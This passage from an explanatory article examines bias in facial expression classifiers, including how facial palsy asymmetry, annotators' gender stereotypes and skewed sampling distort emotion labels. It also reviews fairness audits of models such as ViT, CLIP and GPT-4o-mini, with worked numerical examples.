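Electrodes hide part of the face, so some loss of accuracy is to be expected, but they should not make surprise easier to recognise. ResidualMaskNet probably labelled many faces with electrodes as surprised whatever their expression, which would explain both the 98% accuracy for surprise and the zero for disgust. This is a guess, as the study reports only accuracies. If it is right, the electrodes were a misleading cue but not a shortcut in the usual sense, because FER2013 is very unlikely to contain enough faces with electrodes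 for a network to learn that they predict surprise.

To remove the electrodes, the team used a CycleGAN, which learns to translate pictures from one collection into the style of another without matched pairs. The researchers report an accuracy of up to 83% after removal in a conference abstract listed by Computer Vision Group Jena. That figure matches ResidualMaskNet's result for anger, but the model's average over the six emotions was 46%. They suggest that the software left traces in the pictures or that wearing electrodes changes how people move their faces.

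### Changing symmetry and nothing else

*Facing Asymmetry* first repeated the association test on the real pictures with all 17 classifiers. It tested whether each classifier's happiness output was associated with facial palsy and with the similarity of the two halves of the face, and found a significant association in 33 of the 34 tests. The different cameras could have contributed to these associations, so the researchers needed a way to change symmetry alone.

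They described the problem with a structural causal model. Such a model lists the variables in a process and gives each variable V_i a function that computes it from its direct causes and from outside influences U_i:

V_i = f_i(direct causes of V_i, U_i)

In a simplified model of the Jena recordings, whether someone is a patient affects both how symmetrical their face is and which camera records them. The picture depends on symmetry and camera, and the classifier's output depends on the picture. Someone who selects the least symmetrical faces will mostly get patients, and therefore mostly pictures from the 3D scanner.

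The do-operator represents an intervention rather than a selection. The expression do(symmetry := s) means replacing the function that normally determines symmetry with the fixed value s and leaving all the other functions unchanged, so the camera is the same for every value of s. Adding lipstick to a photograph is also an intervention of this kind if the edit changes nothing else.

To carry out the intervention, the researchers used FLAME, a 3D face model learned from scans of real heads. Separate numbers control a head's identity, pose and expression, and expressions work by moving points on the face away from their neutral positions. If m is the full movement of a point, the researchers placed it as follows:

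right side: neutral position + t × m

left side: neutral position + s × t × m

Here t runs from 0 to 1 as the expression develops, and s is the left side's movement as a fraction of the right side's. At s = 1 both sides move equally, and at s = 0 the left side stays still. If a full smile raises each corner of the mouth by 10 millimetres, then at t = 0.6 and s = 0.5 the right corner rises by 6 millimetres and the left by 3.

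The team generated 200 artificial people. For each person, classifier and emotion, a search algorithm adjusted the expression, moving both sides of the face equally, until the classifier's score for that emotion was as high as possible. The "happy" faces therefore differ between classifiers.

### The average slope

For each face, the researchers recorded the classifier's output at ten values of s and 90 moments in the expression. Their symmetry impact score is the average slope of the output along s:

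S = average over s and t of ∂F/∂s

where F is the output for the intended emotion. A positive score means that the output rises with symmetry. The software estimates each slope from neighbouring values, and the score is the average change per step of s.

Suppose there are only three values of s and two moments, and a classifier gives these outputs for happiness.

| | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
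| Half-developed smile (t = 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Full smile (t = 1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In the upper row, the output rises by 0.10 per step throughout. In the lower row, the slope is 0.30 at the left end and 0.10 at the right end. The slope in the middle is 0.20, which is half the difference between the outputs at the two ends. The six slopes average 0.15, so one more step of symmetry raises the output by 15 percentage points on average.

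The researchers then used a permutation test to check whether such a score could arise by chance. They shuffled the outputs among the values of s, keeping each output at its original moment in the expression, and recalculated the score. In the example, exchanging the outputs for s = 0.5 and s = 1 lowers the score to 0.10. They repeated the shuffle 10,000 times for each face and counted how often the shuffled score was larger in absolute value than the real one.

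With 200 faces and a 5% threshold, about ten would appear significant even if symmetry had no effect. The researchers therefore applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/200, the next below 0.05/199, and so on, until one fails. That p-value and all larger ones count as not significant.

### Results for the 17 classifiers

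All 102 average scores, one for each combination of classifier and emotion, were positive. The effect was always significant for at least 129 of the 200 faces, and usually for all of them. The largest average was 0.0373, for surprise in the version of PosterV2 trained on RAF-DB. Each step of symmetry raised that output by 3.73 percentage points on average, or by roughly a third over the whole range.

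The smallest score was 0.0002, for fear in the network DDAMFN++. That is about a fifth of a percentage point over the whole range, yet it was significant for all 200 faces. The test can detect even a very slight trend if it is steady, so the effect of symmetry found in all 17 classifiers may be too small to matter in practice for some of them.

For smiles, accuracy gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The table covers both the rendered faces and the real ones.

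| Classifier and training data | Score, happiness | Rendered, s = 1 | Rendered, s = 0.5 | Rendered, s = 0 | Healthy people | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResidualMaskingNet, FER2013 | 0.0251 | 100% | 89% | 34% | 92% | 59% |
| EmoNeXt-Large, FER2013 | 0.0207 | 100% | 78% | 29% | 98% | 63% |
| DDAMFN++, AffectNet | 0.0040 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| DDAMFN++, RAF-DB | 0.0134 | 100% | 99% | 69% | 91% | 76% |
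| PosterV2, RAF-DB | 0.0313 | 100% | 80% | 26% | 9% | 38% |

The six FER2013 classifiers recognised an average of 97% of the symmetrical smiles, 60% of those in which the left side moved half as much, and 14% of those in which it didn't move. This large drop is in the same direction as their results for real patients.

However, the score is a poor guide to which classifier would work best for patients. The AffectNet version of DDAMFN++ has one of the lowest scores for happiness because it barely recognised smiles at all. PosterV2, trained on RAF-DB, has the highest score for happiness of all 17 classifiers but did better on patients than on healthy people.

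### A less symmetrical smile or a weaker one

Freezing half of a smile removes half its movement, so the face becomes less expressive as well as less symmetrical. *Facing Asymmetry* treats a classifier as unbiased if its output does not change systematically with s. Such a classifier would have to score a half-frozen smile the same as a full one, and it isn't obvious that it should.

The study's grid includes a comparison that could separate the two explanations. A full smile with the left side frozen (t = 1, s = 0) has as much total movement as a half-developed smile on both sides (t = 0.5, s = 1). In the invented example, the one-sided smile scores 0.50 and the symmetrical one 0.40, so there is no sign that the classifier penalises asymmetry beyond the loss of movement, even though its symmetry impact score is 0.15. The study does not report this comparison for the real classifiers.

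The search for the best expression also makes it more likely that asymmetry will appear to lower the score. Each test starts from the highest-scoring symmetrical face the search found, and most changes to such a face are likely to lower its score. Changing the face by the same amount in some other way would show how much of the drop is specific to asymmetry.

The experiment varies only the symmetry of the movement, since s has no effect on a neutral face (t = 0). It therefore does not test whether classifiers respond to a face that is asymmetrical at rest, which would be an appearance cue and a clearer case of a shortcut. Asymmetry at rest may matter a great deal for real patients. In the Jena team's 3D scans of about 35 patients, the two sides of the face differed in volume by an average of about 12 cubic millimetres when neutral and 14 during a smile, so most of the difference was there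 before the patients moved.

The rendered faces also differ from the patients because they cannot reproduce synkinesis, which all the patients had, and because the researchers froze only the left side. The researchers acknowledge that the rendered faces differ from the photographs used to train the classifiers, but argue that the comparison is fair because every face in it is a rendering. The comparison supports the claim that the movement of one side affects the output, but it is less convincing as an estimate of how large the effect would be in a photograph.

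### When a half-smile looks like contempt

People also consider asymmetry when they read a face. According to *A Psychological Guide to Lower Face Botulinum Toxin Injections*, a one-sided smile often conveys superiority, and a dimple on one side (AU14) may be a sign of contempt. In *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles*, participants judged asymmetrical smiles less happy than symmetrical ones, but still called them really happy 72% of the time.

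The Jena results suggest that some classifiers may make a similar connection. Researchers commonly use two versions of AffectNet, one with seven categories and one that adds contempt as an eighth. Adding contempt made a large difference to two of the networks in *Facing Asymmetry*.

| Smiles recognised | DAN, without contempt | DAN, with contempt | PosterV2, without contempt | PosterV2, with contempt |
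|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, left side frozen | 58% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| Patients | 63% | 46% | 61% | 37% |
| Healthy people | 94% | 91% | 98% | 90% |

HSEmotion showed the same pattern on the rendered faces, falling from 96% to zero. On real faces, both networks that recognised smiles lost much more accuracy for patients than for healthy people.

The simplest explanation is that the networks labelled some one-sided smiles as contempt. Other explanations are possible, because the study does not report which wrong labels the networks chose, and the versions with contempt as a label also gave less certain predictions for symmetrical smiles. A table of wrong answers would show whether one-sided smiles were labelled as contempt.

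If this is what happened, the networks learned a rule that works reasonably well for people who can move both sides of their face but fails for people who try to smile with both sides and cannot. Closed eyes caused similar errors in the network trained on shoulder pain.

A good test would be to ask people to rate the same rendered faces. In *Dynamic properties of successful smiles*, Helwig, Sohre and colleagues (2017) had 802 visitors to the Minnesota State Fair rate a different animated face. In some animations, the left side began to smile up to 200 milliseconds late. The delay, together with the viewer's age, gender and alcohol consumption, explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in the ratings. But all these smiles ended up symmetrical, so the result does not show how people would rate a smile with one side frozen.

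### The team's later work

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, extended the method to real photographs. Their software gradually edits a picture according to a written instruction, so the method doesn't need rendered faces. They also average the absolute values of the slopes, because a property that first raises and then lowers the output could otherwise score near zero. Their example is an age classifier that might rate a young person as older when their hair turns grey, but as young again when it turns platinum white.

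They tested the score on networks that distinguish cats from dogs. One network, trained only on dark cats and light dogs, was 94% accurate on similar pictures and 46% accurate when the colours were reversed. In the example they analysed, changing the fur colour gave a score of 0.0109 for this network and 0.0099 for one trained on ordinary pictures, both significant, but only the biased network changed its answer. A network with a serious shortcut and one without it can therefore have similar, significant scores, which is another reason to report changed answers alongside the score.

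The team has also worked on measuring expressions more directly. *Electromyography-Informed Facial Expression Reconstruction for Physiological-Based Synthesis and Analysis* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs the face under electrodes and links its 3D shape to muscle activity. With such data, researchers could compare people whose muscles were equally active, rather than people given the same instruction. *Atlas of 3D Face Models of Facial Muscle Activation* (Büchner, Volk and colleagues, 2026) covers healthy adults, so researchers would need to record patients separately.

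### Use in clinics

Clinicians already use emotion recognition to assess facial palsy. *Artificial Intelligence in Facial Palsy Treatment*, a systematic review, found four studies that used FaceReader and two that used Affdex, both commercial programs. Neither program was among the 17 classifiers tested in Jena.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Facial Palsy* describes how Boonipat and colleagues applied FaceReader to videos of 15 patients before and after smile-restoring surgery. The program's "happy" signal during posed smiles rose from 13% to 42%, compared with 53% in eight healthy people. Surgery of this kind can make a smile both stronger and more symmetrical, and either change may raise the signal. The signal can't establish whether a patient feels happier, but a surgeon could use it to assess whether the smile looks happier, provided the program's scores match the judgments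 of people who see the patients. For that purpose, it isn't necessarily a problem if the signal responds to both strength and symmetry.

Clinicians can measure facial symmetry without classifying emotions. In *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, researchers used Emotrics, a program that measures distances between points on the face, to assess patients after botulinum toxin injections. The measurements showed significant improvements in the brows, the angle of the smile and the lower lip, although the researchers had to correct some of the points by hand.

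*Facing Asymmetry* suggests that its results could help correct classifiers' outputs for patients, but a fixed correction would probably work badly. In *The Power of Properties*, the classifier gave many of the patients' smiles very high happiness scores and many others very low ones, with fewer in between. Raising every score by the same amount might do too little for the smiles it missed, while making it more likely to label a patient who isn't smiling as happy. The researchers would need recordings of patients' other expressions to find out how often that happens.

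Whatever the cause of the errors, a classifier that misses about four in ten of these patients' smiles is unsuitable for monitoring their mood. Helwig and colleagues point out that other people already often misinterpret those with partial facial paralysis. Strokes can cause such paralysis, so a hospital that used cameras to detect pain or distress would probably have such patients on its wards.

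## Labels that already depend on the person's gender

Unlike the Jena labels, those in most large datasets come from annotators, who can see whether a face is a man's or a woman's. If this influences their answers, the labels depend on gender, and a model can improve its score by using gendered appearance, including hair. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021) examined five datasets for this bias. In web photographs, women were more likely to be labelled "happy" and men "angry", even when software detected the same facial movements.

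### The same movements, different labels

Counting happy men and happy women is not enough to find annotation bias, because the women in a dataset may really smile more. Chen and Joo therefore compared faces with the same action units. They defined happiness as AU6 (raised cheeks) together with AU12 (raised corners of the mouth). By their definition, the labels are unbiased if

P(happy | AU6, AU12, man) = P(happy | AU6, AU12, woman)

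for every combination of the two action units. For anger, they used AU4 (lowered brow), AU5 (raised upper eyelids), AU7 (tightened eyelids) and AU23 (tightened lips).

They detected the action units with OpenFace, the toolkit that Rieger and colleagues had compared with their own network. They first checked it on 24,600 pictures whose action units experts had coded. Its accuracy for AU6 was 85.9% for men and 86.0% for women, and its accuracy for AU12 was 88.7% for men and 88.5% for women.

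Two of the five datasets came from laboratories. The Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces (KDEF) supplied 980 frontal photographs of 70 people, and the Chicago Face Database (CFD) supplied 1,207 photographs of 597 people. The other three, ExpW, RAF-DB and AffectNet, came from the web. The table gives the share of faces labelled happy when AU6 and AU12 were both present, and the share labelled angry when the brow was lowered.

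| Dataset | Happy, men | Happy, women | Angry, men | Angry, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% | 40.5% | 46.5% |
| CFD (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% | 14.5% | 12.6% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% | 29.5% | 6.1% |
| AffectNet (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% | 28.7% | 11.2% |

None of the laboratory differences Chen and Joo could test was statistically significant. The gap for happiness was significant in all three web datasets, and the gap for anger was significant in RAF-DB and AffectNet. In RAF-DB, men with a lowered brow were nearly five times as likely to be labeled "angry" as women with a lowered brow. In ExpW and AffectNet, the gap for happiness was wider when the mouth smiled but the cheeks did not rise. In ExpW, 66.3% of men and 77.0% of women with this expression were labeled "happy".

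Chen and Joo suggest that laboratory pictures are checked by experts, while web photographs are labeled by untrained annotators whose stereotypes influence the labels. They found a similar pattern for age. Among AffectNet faces with AU12 alone, 70.5% of people under 40 were labeled "happy", compared with 58.4% of those aged 40 or over. They found no consistent pattern for race.

### How much of the gap comes from the annotators

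Software that is equally accurate for men and women can still produce a gap between them if one group smiles more. Chen and Joo are therefore wrong to infer from OpenFace's equal accuracy that any remaining gap must come from the annotators. Suppose 55% of the women and 40% of the men in a dataset are smiling, and the software judges 88% of faces correctly, whether or not they smile. Among 1,000 women, it flags 484 real smiles and 54 false ones, so 90% of the flagged women are smiling. Among 1,000 men, it flags 352 real smiles and 72 false ones, so 83% of the flagged men are smiling. Annotators who made no mistakes would therefore still produce a gap of seven points, about as large as the one in ExpW.

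The same effect could explain why the laboratory datasets show no clear gap. Everyone in KDEF posed the same seven expressions, so men and women smile equally often and the software's errors affect them equally. The laboratory datasets are also small. Among CFD faces with AU12 alone, 38.3% of the men and 48.7% of the women were labeled "happy". That gap is nearly as large as the one in ExpW, but the sample was too small for it to be significant.

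Another problem with the anger figures is that Chen and Joo compared four action units one at a time, because they had too few faces to compare every combination. People also lower their brows when they are sad. Cheong, Kalkan and Gunes report in *Causal Structure Learning of Bias for Fair Affect Recognition* that women make up 62% of the sad faces in RAF-DB and only 27% of the angry ones, so a woman's lowered brow in this dataset may be more likely than a man's to express sadness.

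OpenFace was also more accurate at judging women's brows than men's (92.8% against 85.4%). Chen and Joo evened this out by choosing separate thresholds for men and women, which reduced its accuracy for women to 85.5%. If the new threshold flagged more women who were not frowning, a smaller share of the flagged women would look angry. Chen and Joo could not check AU7 or AU23, because the expert codes did not include them.

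Annotation bias is still a plausible cause of part of the gap. Chen and Joo cite psychological research in which people judged women's faces as happier than men's when the smiles were equally intense. However, Chen and Joo's own figures probably overstate the size of this bias.

### Why test accuracy rewards the shortcut

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men have the same slight smile, and annotators label 600 of the women and 400 of the men happy. A model that uses only the expression must give all 2,000 faces the same label, so it matches half of the annotators' labels. A model that recognises gender can label the women "happy" and the men "not happy", which matches 60%.

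Hair also helps predict the label if it is associated with gender. If 800 of the women and 200 of the men have long hair, and hair does not affect the annotators' judgments, the labels are as follows.

| | Labelled happy | Labelled not happy |
|---|---|---|
| Long hair | 560 | 440 |
| Short hair | 440 | 560 |

The rule "long hair means happy" agrees with 56% of the labels, although the annotators did not base their decisions on hair. On test pictures labelled by similar annotators, the three models would again score 50%, 56% and 60%, so an engineer who chose the most accurate model would choose the one that relies on gender. If the slight smile does express happiness, a model that answered "happy" for everyone would be right every time but would score only 50% against the test labels. In a real dataset, relying on gender would improve measured accuracy less, because most smiles are clearer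 than this one.

### Correcting the labels or the model

Chen and Joo tested whether a network learns the gender difference in its training labels. They trained it on ExpW and tested it on part of CFD in which 36.3% of the men and the same share of the women were happy. The network classified 33.4% of the men and 39.2% of the women as happy, a gap of 5.7 points.

They then randomly changed some of the training labels. For each combination of AU6 and AU12, they relabelled some of the happy women as not happy and some of the men who weren't labelled happy as happy, until the same share of women and men was labelled happy. A network trained on these labels had a gap of 0.5 points, which suggests that the association between gender and the labels caused most of the original gap. But the new training set also had equal numbers of men and women for each combination of action units, which may explain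 some of the improvement.

Chen and Joo consider relabelling undesirable because it means training on falsified data. Their alternative, AUC-FER, keeps the original labels but uses action units to decide which faces the network should treat as similar. Before it classifies a picture, the network turns it into a list of numbers, called a representation. Faces with similar representations tend to get the same answer. The training procedure takes three pictures, of which i and j have the same action units and k has different ones, and adds the penalty

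max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + α)

where d is the squared distance between two representations and α is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the matching faces are closer together than the others by at least this margin.

Suppose i is a smiling woman, j a smiling man and k an unsmiling woman. If d(i, j) is 4, d(i, k) is 3 and α is 1, the penalty is 2, because the network has placed the two women closer together than the two smiling people. If training changes the distances to 1 and 5, the penalty falls to zero. The procedure multiplies this penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the cross-entropy loss. A larger weight makes the network rely more on the action units and less on the labels.

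In principle, this also discourages the use of hair, since two people with the same smile and different haircuts should end up close together. However, Chen and Joo measured only the gap between men and women. The table compares their method with ordinary training and with the best of four existing methods for reducing bias. Each figure is in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Expression, training data and network | Ordinary training | Best existing method | AUC-FER |
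|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, ExpW, ResNet-50 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Happy, ExpW, MobileNetV2 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Angry, AffectNet, ResNet-50 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The results for happiness are encouraging, but for anger the advantage over the best existing method is far smaller than the variation between runs. Chen and Joo's results tables list only the gaps, so they do not show whether the method reduces accuracy. The method also relies on OpenFace during training, so any errors OpenFace makes on one group's faces could carry over to the network.

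### When angry men simply appear more often

A dataset can link gender to emotion even if every label is correct, for example if it contains more photographs of angry men than of angry women. *Less can be more* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier to estimate the gender of everyone in AffectNet's training set. Women made up 51% of the faces overall, but 28% of the angry ones and 60% of the happy ones. These counts alone cannot show whether the cause is skewed sampling or annotation bias, such as annotators failing to recognise women's anger.

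To measure the effect of sampling, the researchers drew training sets from AffectNet. They varied the share of women among the angry faces from none to all, and kept the other emotions evenly split between women and men. When all the angry training faces were men, the network's recall for anger (the share of angry faces it recognised) was 44 points lower for women than for men. When they were all women, recall was 47 points higher for women.

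Removing women from the training data for every emotion did much less damage. The gap was then 24 points for anger and averaged only 6 across all emotions, so the network could recognise many expressions on women after training only on men. It did much worse when being a woman predicted that the label would not be "angry", which is strong evidence that it had learned gendered appearance as a cue.

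*Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2022) describes an earlier experiment on FER+, a relabelled version of FER2013. Small imbalances seemed to have no effect on the network. The AffectNet experiment found no such safe range, perhaps because its training sets were much larger.

Skewed sampling is easier to detect and correct than annotation bias. In *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025), networks trained on the most skewed data had error rates up to five points higher on a test set with a milder skew. A gender shortcut therefore raises test accuracy only if the test set shares enough of the bias. Adding photographs of angry women to the training data can correct skewed sampling but not annotation bias. Balancing the test set by gender would not reveal annotation bias either.

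### A causal diagram of the two biases

Cheong and colleagues represent these sources of bias in a causal diagram. The person's gender, the facial expression and the background affect the photograph, and the photograph and the annotator together produce the label. Skewed sampling enters through the photograph, annotation bias through the annotator, and a third kind, contextual bias, through the background, for example if the lighting differs between datasets.

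Cheong and colleagues then used an algorithm to look for possible causal links among RAF-DB's gender, age, race and emotion labels and a network's predictions. Men made up 44% of the sample but 73% of the faces labelled angry. The results were consistent with gender influencing the emotion label directly, or with a hidden factor influencing both. The researchers acknowledge that the cause could be an imbalance in the photographs or the labelling process. The algorithm had no separate measure of the expression, such as action units, which could have helped to distinguish these two causes.

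The algorithm found that only the emotion label, not gender, was directly linked to the network's predictions. This result is reassuring only if the labels are fair. A network that perfectly reproduced the annotators' bias would give the same result, because its predictions would match the labels for both men and women.

### Angry men in a web-scale dataset

The same association appears in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images that was not built for FER and that developers have used to train image generators. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million web addresses from it and analysed the 79,902 usable faces they found. Men were over-represented in anger and disgust, and women in happiness.

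They measured each association with Ducher's Z, a score that is 0 if two properties are unrelated and 1 if they overlap as much as possible. The score was 0.42 for men and anger, and 0.19 for women and happiness. If men make up 60% of the faces, a score of 0.42 means that they make up about 77% of the angry faces (0.60 + 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.768).

The main weakness of this audit is that another classifier, Emo-AffectNet, supplied the emotion labels. It is 66.4% accurate on AffectNet's test set. If it learned from its training data to label men as angry more readily than women, it will overcount angry men in any collection.

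AffectNet includes about 540,000 pictures labelled by a network trained on the hand-labelled ones. Chen and Joo found that, among people with lowered brows in a sample of these pictures, 37.4% of the men and 11.8% of the women were labelled "angry".

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that their tools may be biased. Their 95% confidence interval for men and anger is narrow, from 0.40 to 0.43, but it reflects only sampling uncertainty. They also compared two gender classifiers, which gave similar patterns, but both comparisons used the same emotion labels. Trained coders could check the result by recording the action units in a few thousand of the faces without seeing the classifier's answers.

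### Whether men and women express emotion differently

Annotators might also be responding to real differences between men and women. Women may smile more broadly than men when they are equally happy, which a yes-or-no measure of AU12 would not capture. Or the same slight smile may be a more reliable sign of happiness in one group than in the other. In that case, gender would help a model guess what someone feels, but using it to recognise the expression would still be a shortcut.

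One way to separate these explanations is to keep the expression fixed and change only the person's apparent gender. Kling, Plant and Smith (2003) did this in *The influence of gender and social role* by asking people to rate two versions of the same expression with different hairstyles and clothing. If their ratings of the two versions differed, facial movement could not be the reason.

An experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that the shape of the face matters more than other signs of gender. As Slepian, Weisbuch and colleagues (2011) summarise, male facial features made faces look angrier and female features made them look happier, but male and female clothing did not have this effect. If annotators of web photographs behave the same way, hair may have little influence on their labels. A model could still use hair, as in the numerical example, because hair is associated with the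 facial features that do influence the labels.

Other experiments differ on the direction of the bias. In *Is Emotion Perception Altered by Gaze Direction, Gender Appearance, and Gender Identity*, van der Wel et al. (2024) found that people rated anger faster and as more intense on male faces. But in *Model gender influences emotion categorization*, 84 adults judged faces on a scale from neutral to angry and were more likely to call the women angry, even after feedback on their answers. The photographed women may have made stronger expressions than the men, or people may judge faint anger differently from obvious anger. Either way, some groups of annotators may not have the bias that Chen and Joo describe.

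Researchers can also compare labels with what people say they felt. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) did this for text, using 1,001 descriptions of events for which the writer's emotion was known. Annotators chose the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. These error rates don't show why annotators did worse for men, who may have described their emotions less clearly.

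Researchers could use a 3D model like the one used in Jena to apply identical facial movements to masculine and feminine heads. Any difference in the labels would then come from how annotators responded to the heads. To find out whether men and women also express emotions differently, researchers would need recordings of people who reported their feelings, and trained coders to measure the strength of each movement.

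## Accuracy compared across gender, race and age

A model trained on skewed photographs or biased labels is likely to treat some groups differently from others. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) found that two commercial services scored Black basketball players as showing more negative emotions than white players. Three audits from 2025 used larger datasets to look for gaps between groups in newer models. They found many, but it is harder to tell how many come from shortcuts.

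### Basketball players with similar smiles

Rhue tested Face++ and Microsoft's Face API on 400 official portraits of NBA players from the 2016–17 season. Rhue writes in *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test* (The Conversation) that the players are similar in age, gender, clothing and athleticism, and that all look at the camera. On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous.

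White players might simply have smiled more, so Rhue also compared players with similar smiles. Face++ gave two of them these scores out of 100:

| | Darren Collison (Black) | Gordon Hayward (white) |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 48.7 | 48.1 |
| Happiness | 39.2 | 59.7 |
| Anger | 27 | 0.13 |

For Face++, the racial gap in anger scores remained however much the players smiled. Microsoft's racial gap in contempt scores appeared when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened. A network that combined skin tone with expression would produce Microsoft's pattern, just as hair in the invented example could outweigh a faint scowl but not a furious one.

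However, two players with equal smile scores could differ in how far they lowered their brows, and Rhue does not report having anyone code the action units. The portraits also had no emotion labels, so the study compares the services' scores rather than their error rates.

Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from general use four years later. Its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* cites privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the difficulty of generalising from expressions to feelings across regions and demographic groups. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft kept the capability for accessibility tools such as its Seeing AI app. Its *Face Detection Operations* lists emotion and gender as retired, but customers with a "responsible use case" can still ask for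 smile, age, hair and make-up detection. Face++ continued to advertise its service, and its *Emotion Recognition* offers confidence scores for several emotions.

### Four ways to measure a gap

Suppose a model labels 200 faces from each of two groups as happy or not happy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Happy faces | 100 | 50 |
| Happy faces labelled happy | 90 | 40 |
| Other faces | 100 | 150 |
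| Other faces labelled happy | 20 | 15 |

Auditors commonly use four fairness measures:

- **Equal opportunity** requires equal recall, the share of happy faces that the model labels happy. Here recall is 90% for group A and 80% for group B, a gap of 10 points.
- **Equalized odds** requires equal recall and an equal rate of false alarms. The model wrongly labels 20% of group A's other faces happy and 10% of group B's, so it fails on both counts.
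- **Demographic parity** requires the model to give the label equally often in both groups. It labels 55% of group A happy and 27.5% of group B, a gap of 27.5 points.
- **Treatment equality** compares the balance of errors. Dividing the share of happy faces missed by the share of false alarms gives 0.5 for group A and 2 for group B.

Even a perfect model would fail demographic parity here, because half of group A is happy but only a quarter of group B is. This model labels people in group A happy more readily, whether or not they are. Equal opportunity ignores false positives, so it makes the model look better at recognizing happiness in group A.

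### Six models and four datasets

Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, applied all four measures to six models. They merged AffectNet, ExpW, FER2013 and RAF-DB into one set of 404,755 training and 22,858 validation pictures. They used this set to train three convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network that splits a picture into patches and learns how they relate. They also retrained the last part of CLIP, which had learned from pictures and their captions. They only asked the sixth model, OpenAI's small general-purpose GPT-4o-mini, to name each expression.

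For each measure, they recorded the gap between groups for the expression where it was largest. They then averaged these gaps over the four measures and over gender, race and age to get one bias score per model. The last column below shows the score recalculated without treatment equality.

| Model | Accuracy | Largest recall gap, gender | Largest recall gap, race | Largest recall gap, age | Bias score | Without treatment equality |
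|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 57.3% | 11.8 | 20.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| ResNet | 54.7% | 9.5 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 14.6 | 10.7 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1% | 10.9 | 19.2 | 8.5 | 15.3 | 10.7 |
| ViT | 59.2% | 11.9 | 25.2 | 5.8 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 15.4 | 27.3 | 9.4 | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.6% | 17.9 | 28.9 | 9.6 | 19.1 | 11.9 |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini and ViT are the most accurate models and also the most biased. The bias ranking depends heavily on one measure, treatment equality, which produces much larger numbers than the others. Without it, CLIP has the worst bias score and the six models are much closer together. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate when the researchers averaged results over the separate datasets, but only fourth on the merged dataset they used to measure bias.

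Recording only the worst expression also makes the scores sensitive to chance. If the validation pictures have the same mix as the merged datasets, they include only about ten disgusted faces classed as Indian. One more error could then lower recall for those faces by about ten percentage points.

The demographic parity results need a different caution because the labels themselves differ by gender. In the merged datasets, about 53% of the women and 35% of the men are labelled happy, a gap of 18 points. The six models' gaps in predicting happiness range from 12.8 to 16.1 points. On data with that mix, a model that reproduced every label correctly would look more biased by this measure than any of the six models.

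The gender, race and age labels are estimates from another program, DeepFace. The dataset statistics imply that it labeled about 41% of AffectNet's faces as women, whereas the classifier that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used labeled 51% as women. DeepFace also estimated that 98% of the people in the merged datasets were between 16 and 53 years old. The small accuracy gaps between age groups in the table are therefore weak evidence about children or older people.

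Merging the datasets could also create a gender gap. DeepFace classified only about 29% of the people in ExpW as women, and ExpW was the hardest of the four datasets, with an average accuracy of 48.7%, compared with 68.2% for RAF-DB. A model that did equally well on men and women within each dataset could still do worse on men overall, because a larger share of the men than of the women come from ExpW.

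### Gaps larger than chance

*A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models* (Lian and Celiktutan, 2025) avoided several of these problems. It used a single large dataset, AffectNet, and tested whether gaps between groups could be due to chance. Other researchers had already had people label the test images for gender, race and age. These labels record how each person looks to others, not how that person identifies.

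Lian and Celiktutan measured equal opportunity and, like the Jena team, used a permutation test. Suppose a model recognises all four smiles in group A and two of four in group B, a gap of 50 points. Of the 28 ways to distribute two errors among eight faces, six put both in group B. A gap this large in group A's favour would therefore arise by chance 21% of the time, well above the usual 5% threshold. With more faces, listing every arrangement is impractical, so Lian and Celiktutan shuffled the group labels at random 10,000 times for each comparison.

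The researchers trained eight networks, four convolutional and four transformers, and published detailed results for the largest version of Swin, one of the transformers. The table shows the group with the largest significant gap in recall below the best-recognised group, in percentage points.

| Expression | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Men, 4.9 | None | 40–69, 3.1 |
| Anger | Women, 9.3 | Black, 7.8 | 70 and over, 30.1 |
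| Sadness | Men, 3.2 | Indian, 11.8 | 20–39, 33.1 |
| Fear | None | East Asian, 16.6 | 70 and over, 25.3 |
| Disgust | Men, 9.0 | Indian, 5.7 | 70 and over, 34.2 |
| Surprise | None | East Asian, 10.9 | 20–39, 15.3 |
| Neutral | Men, 2.4 | Indian, 5.8 | 70 and over, 25.2 |

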